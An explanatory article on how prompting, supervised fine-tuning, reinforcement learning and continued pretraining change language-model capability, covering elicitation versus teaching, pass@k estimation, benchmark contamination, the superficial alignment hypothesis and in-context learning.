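# How prompting, fine-tuning and further training differ in their effects on model capability

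## What does each method change, and how is capability measured?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly calculating which words are likely to come next. In this way it can answer questions, write software or work through a mathematical proof. Companies and research groups train these models on trillions of words, then improve them for particular uses in several ways. The cheapest is to write a better prompt, the text that a user gives the model. Developers can also train the model further on examples of good answers, on rewards for its own successful attempts, or on more text of a chosen kind.

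Prompting, fine-tuning and further training can all raise a model's test results, but the reason for the rise is much harder to establish. A method may bring out an ability that the model already had but did not show by default, which researchers call *elicitation*, or it may create a new ability. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what each method changes and what the tests measure.

### Weights, context and the next token

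A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *weights*, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold everything the model retains from training. Its *context* is the text it is currently working on, which includes the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. For example, the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six openly released models. The one the team labels 7B, for roughly 7 billion weights, has about 9 billion including the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. It chooses among 250,624 possible tokens. Its context held up to 8,192 tokens during pretraining, and later training extended this to about half a million.

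To produce a token, the model turns each token of the context into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, 36 in this case. In each layer the weights determine how the numbers for one token combine with those for the tokens before it. At the end comes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula named softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

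T is the *temperature*, which the user or tester sets. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores, and a high one spreads it out. The program draws a token, adds it to the context and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make an answer with a probability of 0.09. This product becomes tiny for long answers, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

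### The methods and their objectives

Prompting changes the context but not the model's weights. When instructions or worked examples in the prompt improve the results, researchers call this *in-context learning*. *Chain of thought*, the reasoning steps a model writes before its final answer, also changes the context, because each step becomes part of the context for the tokens that follow. These effects last only as long as the text stays in the context.

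The other methods change the weights. They start from a *base model*, which has gone through pretraining on general text and no later training to follow instructions or solve tasks. *Continued pretraining* carries on with next-token prediction on a new body of text; developers call it *mid-training* when it comes before the stages that follow. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. *Reinforcement learning* lets the model write its own answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. In a notation close to that of Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the objectives are:

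```
Continued pretraining:   maximise  Σ log π(x_t | x_<t)
SFT:                     maximise  Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)
Reinforcement learning:  maximise  E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_start)
```

π is the model, treated as a rule that assigns probabilities. In the first line, x_t is token number t of a text and x_<t is everything before it. In the second, x is a prompt and y is the target answer. In the third, y is an answer sampled from the model, r(x, y) is its reward, and E is the average over many prompts and sampled answers. π_start is the model before this stage of training, and β, which is zero or larger, sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_start.

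The first two lines differ only in the data and in which tokens count towards the objective. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), which trained models for software engineering, counted every token during mid-training but masked out tokens from users and tools during SFT. Continued pretraining thus trains a model to predict the questions as well as the answers.

The *KL divergence* in the third line measures how far one model's output probabilities have moved from another's. It is the average, over answers sampled from the new model, of log π(y | x) − log π_start(y | x), and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Suppose a problem has only two possible answers, and training raises the probability of the right one from 2% to 80%. The divergence is then 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.02) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.98), or about 2.6. In an experiment with the 1B model OLMo 2, *From Training Exposure to Membership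 Evidence* (2026) used a β of 0.01, which would make the penalty for this large change 0.026. The average reward would rise by 0.78 if a correct answer received a reward of 1, and in that experiment it received 10. The penalty is small relative to the reward at such settings, and some developers omit it. In *Olmo 3*, the report on a fully open family of 7B and 32B models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) dropped the term and described this as common practice.

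The variants differ in what earns a reward. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), an automatic check compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. *Preference training* uses judgements by people or another AI system about which of two answers is better. In its best-known form, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to these judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut that omits the reward model and the sampling. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the reference point.

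Wang and colleagues show that these methods share one mechanism. Each training step computes the change in the weights that would make a certain token more probable, then multiplies that change by a coefficient. The coefficient is 1 for every target token in pretraining and SFT, but depends on the reward in reinforcement learning. The version in Olmo 3 samples a group of answers to the same prompt and sets the coefficient for each answer's tokens to that answer's reward minus the group's average. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the coefficient is +0.75 for tokens in the correct answers and −0.25 for tokens in the wrong ones. If all 16 are wrong, every coefficient is zero and the weights do not change.

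The main difference between SFT and reinforcement learning is who writes the text the model trains on. SFT can push a model towards an answer it would almost never have written. When that answer comes from a stronger model, SFT is a form of *distillation*. Reinforcement learning uses *on-policy data*, which is text sampled from the model being trained, so it can only strengthen what appears in those samples.

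Developers can apply any of the weight-changing methods with fewer resources by training a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B·A, to a weight matrix W in the model. A square W with 4,096 rows has 16.8 million entries. A rank-8 adapter for it, in which B has eight columns and A has eight rows, has 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many.

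### The usual order and the amount of data

Developers usually run pretraining first, then mid-training, SFT, preference training and RLVR. The last three make up *post-training*. Olmo 3 follows this order, with DPO as its preference training. For the largest K2-Horizon model, developers instead trained five specialists by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model, and applied SFT last to close the remaining gaps.

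| Stage | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) | K2-Horizon (375B) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 to 5.9 trillion tokens | 15.1 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens, then 50 to 100 billion from a mix rich in long documents | 1.9 trillion tokens, including long documents |
| SFT | about 2.3 million examples | 330 billion tokens, after reinforcement learning |
| Preference training | 200,000 pairs of answers | none in the main sequence |
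| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | five specialist models, later merged |

*Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, has eight stages. It starts with SFT, continues with six rounds of reinforcement learning for skills such as reasoning, coding and tool use, and ends with RLHF.

Post-training uses far fewer tokens than the training before it. According to figures collected in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), SmolLM3, a 3B model, saw 11.2 trillion tokens before post-training and 37.5 billion during it, and Olmo 3 used 45 billion in post-training. In both cases, post-training accounted for less than 1% of the total. But the scale of each method varies between models. The SFT stage of the large K2-Horizon model used more than three times as many tokens as Olmo 3's 100-billion-token mid-training run, so results from a small fine-tuning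 experiment may not apply to it.

The distinction between base and post-trained models has also become less clear. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and written-out reasoning into their mid-training data "to lay groundwork for post-training", and the K2 Team added records of models acting as agents. A recent base model may therefore have already been trained on many worked solutions. If a short round of reinforcement learning then produces a large gain, mid-training may account for part of it.

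### A score is evidence of a capability

A score is the share of test items that a grader marked correct, for one model, one prompt format and one way of sampling. A capability is more general. *ECBD* (2024), a framework for designing tests, points out that capabilities often cannot be observed directly and that a benchmark can only gather evidence about them. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of test items that pose similar demands, whichever benchmark they come from. By this definition, a model that adds fractions correctly in one layout but fails in another may lack the capability, even though it has a score on fractions.

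A test score can understate or overstate a model's capability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics and gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks for an understanding that other people can be mistaken. A base model may fail the test because it does not answer in the required format, even though it assigns a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one. A high score can also be misleading if the model has seen the questions before.

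### pass@k and coverage

Because a model samples its answers, it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *pass@1* is the expected share of problems solved with one attempt each. *pass@k* is the expected share solved by at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 2%. The chance that 64 independent attempts all fail is 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%, so its pass@64 is about 73%.

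Testers do not know the true rate and have to estimate it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the estimator that is now standard. For each problem one draws n answers, where n is at least k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. The result for a benchmark is the average over its problems. With 10,000 samples and 200 successes, the formula gives the 73% of the example. With 200 samples it gives 79% for four successes and 69% for three, so on hard problems the estimate for any single one is noisy.

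Chen and colleagues applied this to Codex, a 12B model trained on code, using 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. A model's *coverage* is the range of problems it solves at least once in many attempts, and pass@k at a large k is the usual measure. Without a way to recognise the right answer, a user will solve fewer problems than coverage indicates. A version of Codex with further fine-tuning solved 77.5% of the problems at least once in 100 samples. Picking the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability solved 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% from a single attempt.

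The measure matters for reinforcement learning because a model learns nothing from a group of answers that contains no successes. With groups of 16 answers, the problem from the example produces at least one success in only about 28% of groups. Researchers also disagree about whether such training adds new solutions or only increases the frequency of correct answers the model already produces (*sharpening*), and the dispute centres on comparisons of coverage before and after training.

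The best sampling temperature can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed. For a 679M-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since varied attempts help only when there are many of them. A test that uses one temperature for every k can therefore underestimate a model's pass rate at low or high k.

### Guessing, contamination and format

With enough attempts, a model can get a high pass@k by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) examined a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with no reinforcement learning on these problems, reached a pass@k of 100% at 8,192 attempts. A program that picked one of the 30 values at random on each attempt would have a pass@64 of 89%, higher than that of the model in the example above. Multiple-choice tests are even easier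 to pass by guessing, so *INFUSER* (2026) left them out of its pass@k comparisons.

Dragoi and colleagues propose counting only the problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Across five mathematical tasks that differed from the training problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved an average of 14.9% of problems at τ = 0.2 and 1.1% at τ = 0.8. After a common form of RLVR, it solved 22.7% and 12.0%. The threshold filters out lucky guesses, but it also discards rare successes that are genuine. When a guess is very unlikely to succeed, as with a long program that must pass its tests, one success in a hundred attempts is real evidence, and plain pass@k measures coverage better.

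Contamination is the presence of test problems in the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 34M to 344M weights on text in which they deliberately included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, which has 5,000 competition problems. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the ceiling, but they fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Contamination also distorted the apparent effect of later training. SFT on separate MATH problems improved the models' predictions on the test when pretraining had included fewer than 10 copies of it, but worsened them when there had been more, because the models lost some of what they had memorised. These thresholds may not apply to current models, which are much larger.

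Larger models show the same kind of problem. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a subset of that test, and the model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word. Training with random rewards had improved this model's results on MATH-500, but on newly made calculation problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

Completion tests of this sort can flag problems a model has never seen and miss ones it has. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, ran one on seven models, using competition problems published after all seven models were released. Given the first 80% of a problem, the models completed 6.2% of the problems exactly, mostly because the missing part was short and easy to predict. Given the first 60%, they completed none. Two models distilled from heavily flagged Qwen2.5-Math bases showed almost no verbatim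 recall, so a lack of recall is weak evidence that a model has not seen the benchmark.

Format can shift scores as much as training does. A grader has to find the final answer in the model's text and decide whether it matches the solution. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used program for grading mathematics marked only about 70% of the benchmark's own reference solutions as correct, until they and its developers fixed it. Base models are especially likely to be marked wrong because of format, since they haven't been trained to put an answer where the grader looks for it. A few examples in the prompt or a little fine-tuning can fix that and raise the score without changing mathematical ability. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which correcting a prompt template improved results more than reinforcement learning did.

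## How much information does it take to adapt a model to a task?

Post-training uses a tiny share of a model's training tokens, yet it turns a program that continues text into one that follows instructions. One explanation is that the model already had most of the ability. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, where "alignment" means adapting a model to user requests. The hypothesis is that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and later training teaches it which format to use with users. If so, they reasoned, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

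"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, to produce a model called LIMA. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 65% of cases against OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had gone through RLHF, and in 43% against GPT-4. The same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples did worse than LIMA. Adding 30 sample dialogues to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%. In a separate test on a 7B model, training on up to 16 times as many examples from one source did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the answers.

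Two other kinds of evidence suggest that adapting a model takes little information. LoRA adapters can fit a model to a new task by training less than 1% as many weights as the model has. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* reported strong instruction following from base models using only in-context learning, which leaves the weights unchanged. Later projects such as LIMO and s1 argued that a small number of training examples can also be enough for mathematical reasoning.

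### Scores that keep rising with more data

LIMA's main evidence was preference ratings, and raters may favor the format that the fine-tuning taught. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, checked this on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math word problems. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K training problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K copy in 0.24%.

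They also found that accuracy kept rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, D, roughly as a·D^(1/b). For Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so the curve gives 36% at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500, the full training set. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by about 1.35, compared with only 1.10 for coding. The mathematics curve must flatten eventually, since it would otherwise pass 100% at about 280,000 examples.

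Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Format errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic continued to fall. This is good evidence that the later gains go beyond format, but weaker evidence that the reasoning is new, because a model may also be learning to apply an existing ability more reliably. The researchers allow for both readings.

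The result of their test of new knowledge is also somewhat unclear. They collected 100 news events from after the model's March 2023 cutoff and wrote questions that required an extra step, such as naming the father of the singer whose song was streamed most on Spotify in 2023. Fine-tuning on the events raised the base model's score on these questions from 12% to 37%. It raised the score of a copy that had first trained on other multi-step questions from 27% to 55%, so the gains were nearly equal, at 25 and 28 points. The earlier training made a larger difference when the event was in the prompt, where the base model scored 34% and the copy scored 71%.

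Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also objects to the hypothesis. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay for his newsletter Interconnects, he accepts that post-training mostly extracts what a base model already contains. He compares post-training to the work of a Formula 1 team that keeps the same chassis and engine all season and gains speed by improving the aerodynamics. But he objects to the word "superficial", because the extracted behaviour includes long chains of thought, which raise scores on hard reasoning tests. His own team also raised the average score of a model called OLMoE Instruct from 35 to 48, mainly by improving its post-training. He agrees with Zhou and colleagues about where most of the ability comes from, but expects far more from post-training than they do.

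### Prompts, data and adapters as programs

Part of this dispute is about words, since the original hypothesis did not define "knowledge" or "capabilities". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Tomás Vergara-Browne and colleagues, replaces them with a quantity in bits. It asks how long a computer program must be to reach a given score on a task when the program can use a model's weights:

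```
C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }
```

A task T consists of a supply of inputs and a rule for scoring answers. The target score is δ, the model's weights are θ, and P_θ is a program P with access to those weights. C(T_δ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score without the model, and C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest P for which P_θ reaches it. For word problems, the program without the model would presumably be very long, since it would have to handle English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. The hypothesis is that for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small.

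No procedure can compute the minimum for every task. The definition builds on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, which also cannot be computed in general. But the size of any working program is an upper bound, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues turned each way of adapting a model into a Python program and measured the script plus any data or added weights it loads. They did not count the model itself or the standard software libraries.

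| Method | What the program stores | What it does before answering | Length of the script alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | a compressed prompt | restores the prompt and puts it before each question | 3,704 bits |
| Fine-tuning on examples | compressed training examples | restores the examples and trains the model on them | 2,832 bits |
| LoRA adapter | the adapter's weights, at 16 bits each | adds the adapter to the model | 8,376 bits |

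The compression uses the model's own predictions. Text that the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so the three-token answer with a probability of 0.09 in the earlier example would take about 3.5 bits. Very likely text takes almost no bits, and the number rises as the text becomes less likely. A prompt's length in bits therefore reflects what it adds to the model more than how many words it contains.

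Fine-tuning can change billions of weights, but the program does not need to store them because it can repeat the training from the examples. This makes data a compact way to describe a fine-tuned model. For SmolLM3 3B, storing the change in each weight as a single bit would take 3 billion bits, while the largest training set in the experiments takes about 30 million. Adapters fall in between. The rank-8 adapter described earlier takes about a million bits for a single square matrix with 4,096 rows.

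### What short programs achieve

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3-7B and Olmo3-32B on GSM8K, English-to-French translation and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as "use only lowercase". They used checkpoints from the end of the first pretraining stage, before mid-training could add a high concentration of worked solutions.

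Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. The script takes up most of a program this short, leaving at most about 1,500 bits for a prompt or training examples. That is far too little to explain how to solve word problems, so nearly all of the ability must already have been in the weights. Some of the gain probably comes from fixing the format problem described earlier. In translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

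Higher scores require much longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of 1.2 million bits, about the size of one photograph. That program is some 275 times as long as the short program and scored 6 points higher. Even the largest programs did not improve on this score substantially. The best method also depends on the length allowed, although the exact order varies by model and task. Prompts give the best results among the shortest programs, fine-tuning on a subset of the examples at medium lengths, and adapters among the longest.

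This answers part of the objection from rising scores, because a model can need only a few hundred bytes to reach a good score and still need a great deal of data to reach its best one. But the definition doesn't specify how short a program must be, or how high its score, for the adaptation to count as superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled threshold, so they report the whole curve of score against program length. This makes the hypothesis a matter of degree, so no single result can confirm or refute it.

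The framework also suggests another explanation for an earlier result. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counted knowledge as superficial only if a base model could gain it through changes to its final layer, which turns internal numbers into token scores. These changes left a gap on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied this method to Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate. The gap therefore does not show that the model lacked the knowledge, since the method may have been a poor way to reach it.

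### What post-training does to the length

In the same measurements, pretraining made high scores possible, and post-training shortened the programs needed to reach them. With random weights, the best score the team could reach with Olmo3-7B on GSM8K was 1.1%, however long the program. With pretrained weights it was 67.6%, but that took a program of about 5 million bits. On IFEval, the pretrained model needed 25 million bits for its best score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further gain on either test.

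Post-training also raised the best scores, for example from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3 on GSM8K. This is some evidence against the idea that post-training only uncovers abilities the pretrained model already has, but it doesn't disprove it, because a better program for the pretrained model may exist.

Several limits apply to these comparisons:

- All the lengths are upper bounds, and some are clearly loose. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only at 50 billion bits, about the size of a full set of retrained weights. But the training data behind those weights takes only about 30 million bits, and in principle a program could repeat the training from it.
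- Post-training for both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval. The later checkpoints had already absorbed material that a program for the earlier ones had to supply, which could explain part of the fall in length.
- Mid-training lies between the pretrained and post-trained checkpoints, so post-training may not deserve all the credit.
- The length of a program leaves out the cost of finding it. The team trained its adapters for GSM8K on a set of 395,000 problems, however small the resulting file.

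### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

If a model already has an ability, training very few of its weights might be enough to bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* tested this by training a small, randomly chosen set of a model's weights while keeping the rest fixed. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, though half was not typical. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of the gap. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold 200 bytes and 10,000 hold 20 kilobytes, which is in line with the short programs for GSM8K. Across several model families and sizes, the share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained weights grew.

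Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that could separate elicitation from teaching. They imagine that Alice has trained a model and wants Bob to have it too. Bob has the starting model and the training questions, but not the answers. Alice sends the answers one at a time, compressed with the current model, and both update their copies after each one. At the end Bob has the trained model, and the total number of bits sent is a measure of what the answers contained. The *excess description length* (EDL) is that total minus the bits the finished model would need for the same number of new answers:

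```
EDL = Σ_i [ loss of the model before example i on answer i − test loss of the final model ]
```

Suppose a model starts by guessing among four options, a loss of 2 bits per answer, and training on 1,000 examples reduces the loss to 0.1 bits. If the first example produces the whole improvement, the excess description length (EDL) is 1.9 bits. If the loss falls steadily over all 1,000 examples, the EDL is about 950 bits. Accuracy tests before and after training would give the same results in both cases. Memorising random answers gives an EDL near zero because it does not help the model answer new questions.

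*Bits That Count* applied the measure to several model families, on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and a few bits from a single example were often enough to reach a large part of a model's best performance. A low figure alone doesn't show that the ability already existed, since a simple new rule may also take few bits to learn. The study therefore included controlled experiments, which linked the pattern to whether the model had relevant prior knowledge.

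### How far each stage moves the weights

Bits measure how compactly one can describe a change to a model. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) instead measures how far each training stage moves the weights and how much that movement affects the model's predictions. The distance is the size of the change divided by the size of the weights, with both treated as long vectors. *Leverage* compares the change's effect on next-token predictions with the effect of a random change of the same size. The effect is measured as a KL divergence for a small step in the direction of the change. A leverage of 1 means the update alters the predictions no more than a random change of the same size would.

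| Stage | Distance, as a share of the weights' size | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches of pretraining, Olmo-3-7B | 37% to 38% | 0.78 to 0.95 |
| SFT, Olmo-3-7B | 15% to 16% | 5.4 to 5.7 |
| RLVR applied directly to the base model, Olmo-3-7B | 0.06% to 0.15% | 388 to 1,508 |
| DPO, OLMo-2-1B | 0.085% | 1,452 |
| RLVR after DPO, OLMo-2-1B | 0.053% | 563 |

Reinforcement learning and DPO thus barely move the weights, but they move them in directions to which the output is very sensitive. This fits the view that such training adjusts how a model uses the abilities it already has. However, the difference in leverage between training stages is partly due to how far each stage moves the weights. In controlled runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the leverage of both SFT and DPO fell as training went on, and at equal distance DPO had only two to four times the leverage of SFT. The training recipe also matters.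 On OLMo-2-1B, a plain version of DPO had about a fifth of the leverage of the released recipe.

Leverage also counts any change in the output, whether in tone or in mathematical skill, so a high value does not show a large gain in capability. Many weights can change even when the distance is short. The DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B moved the weights by less than a thousandth of their size but changed about half of them.

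## How far can a better prompt improve a model?

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so any gain has to come from a better input. Instructions specify the task, and examples show what questions and answers look like. Asking for written steps makes the model work out intermediate results before it answers.

Changing the prompt can greatly raise or lower a model's score. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail. The search added irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins to ordinary instructions, and the model's score on AIME-2025, a set of 30 competition problems, fell from 76% to 10%. A low score with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

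### How examples in the prompt take effect

Researchers partly understand how in-context learning works. Current language models are transformers, networks whose layers contain *attention heads*, and each head carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. An *induction head* continues repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the context and "A" appears again, the head makes "B" more likely. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that the training time small transformers need to form these heads grows with the square of the context length.

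*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether larger models depend on these heads by setting their output to zero. Models with 0.5B and 1.5B weights then predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance. A 3B model still did better than chance, but much worse than before. Zeroing the same number of other heads made little difference.

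To work out a rule from examples and apply it to a new case, a model must do more than copy tokens. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) recounts earlier work showing that a few heads in the middle layers encode the task implied by the examples. Researchers can average the output of these heads into a single *function vector*. When they add this vector to the model's internal numbers, the model performs the task with no examples in the prompt. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined "off-by-one addition", in which the answer in each example is one too high, as in 1 + 1 = 3. It found heads that are arranged much like induction heads but pass on an operation, "add one", instead of a token. The same heads also help with a simple cipher and with addition in base 8. This suggests that examples can get a model to perform a task it has probably rarely seen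 by combining operations it already has.

### What a fixed model can be prompted to do

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor. In this view the model behaves as if it had a probability for each kind of task in its training data, and the prompt is evidence about which task it faces:

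```
P(next token | prompt) = Σ_task P(task | prompt) · P(next token | task, prompt)
```

Suppose the intended task starts with a probability of 1%, and each example is 50 times as likely under that task as under the alternatives. One example raises the probability to 34%, two raise it to 96% and three to 99.9%, after which further examples add almost nothing. But if the probability starts at zero, no number of examples can raise it. Genewein and colleagues conclude that prompting has some limits that only changing the weights can overcome. In practice, it is hard to know which tasks start at zero, since a model may be able to assemble an unfamiliar task from familiar parts.

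*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) shows that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt, but its proof uses a transformer built for the purpose. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) points out that results of this kind rely on particular weights that training may never reach.

Proofs about models with less specially chosen weights show tighter limits on prompting. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a dataset of two examples that no prompt of any length can make a one-layer transformer reproduce, provided the transformer meets certain assumptions. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) shows that prompts made of ordinary tokens cannot make a fixed transformer solve every task with an arbitrarily small error if their length grows no faster than a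 polynomial. None of these proofs establishes how much a prompt can improve a real model on a useful task, so that has to be measured in experiments.

### Adding more examples

GPT-3 had a context of 2,048 tokens, enough for only a few examples. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) notes that contexts of 128,000 tokens, as in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, can fit hundreds or thousands.

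The gains from adding examples to a prompt usually flatten long before the context is full. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), which tested translation into languages with little training data, scores levelled off after about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples and fell as the examples approached the model's limit of a million tokens. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) increased the number of examples from 8 to 512 on tasks such as classifying rows of data tables. Accuracy rose by about 1.8% for o3-mini and 4.7% for GPT-5-mini, but by more than 15% for a model given continued pretraining for this purpose. How much a model gains from examples therefore depends partly on its earlier training.

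Worked solutions in a prompt affect models differently from simple pairs of questions and answers. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, gave models up to 128 examples. Ordinary instruction-tuned models improved steadily on classification as examples were added. On mathematics and detective stories, where the examples included reasoning, their scores were unstable and often fell, even for Llama 3.3 70B. Models trained to reason kept improving. Qwen3-14B rose from 66.2% on geometry with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, but scored 65.8% with the same 128 examples when its reasoning mode was switched off.

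The choice and order of examples affect reasoning and classification differently. When Chung and colleagues chose as examples the training questions most similar to each test question, results improved for classifying bank customers' queries but got worse for mathematics, where two problems can look alike and still need different methods. As the number of examples grew, their order mattered less for classification but more for reasoning. Arranging the examples so that the topic changed gradually raised the score on one mathematics task by up to 5.4 points.

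### Chain of thought, requested and unrequested

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues found that including examples with written-out reasoning in the prompt could greatly improve a large model's answers to arithmetic and logic questions. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got part of the improvement by adding only the sentence "Let's think step by step". According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, that sentence often helped less than examples written for the task, and both methods needed a sufficiently large model. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a longer answer allows more computation before the model produces a result.

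Developers have since trained models on large amounts of written reasoning, and many models now reason without being asked. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several prompts on GSM8K, the test of grade-school word problems. The table shows the best accuracy, in percent, for each kind of example.

| Model | Question only | With "Let's think step by step" | Examples written by people | Examples written by the model |
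|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B, trained for mathematics | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Llama still gained 14 points from the sentence, since it often answered before reasoning. Human-written examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues think such examples distract a model by making it imitate an unfamiliar style. Examples in the model's own style gave better results, which fits this explanation. The grading method also affected the scores. With one human-written example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the dataset's format, but 86.9% when the researchers prompted the model to state its final number.

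Telling a model to "Solve this step by step" may have no effect if the model has a built-in reasoning mode. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (Salah and Muneer, 2026) tested Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level problems at four temperatures. With reasoning on, adding the instruction changed accuracy by between −7.7 and +7.7 points. These differences may be due to chance, since 7.7 points is only three problems and the model answered each problem once per setting. Over all four temperatures, it answered correctly in 87 of 156 attempts without the instruction and 85 with it. Turning the reasoning mode off reduced accuracy from more than 50% to less than 10%.

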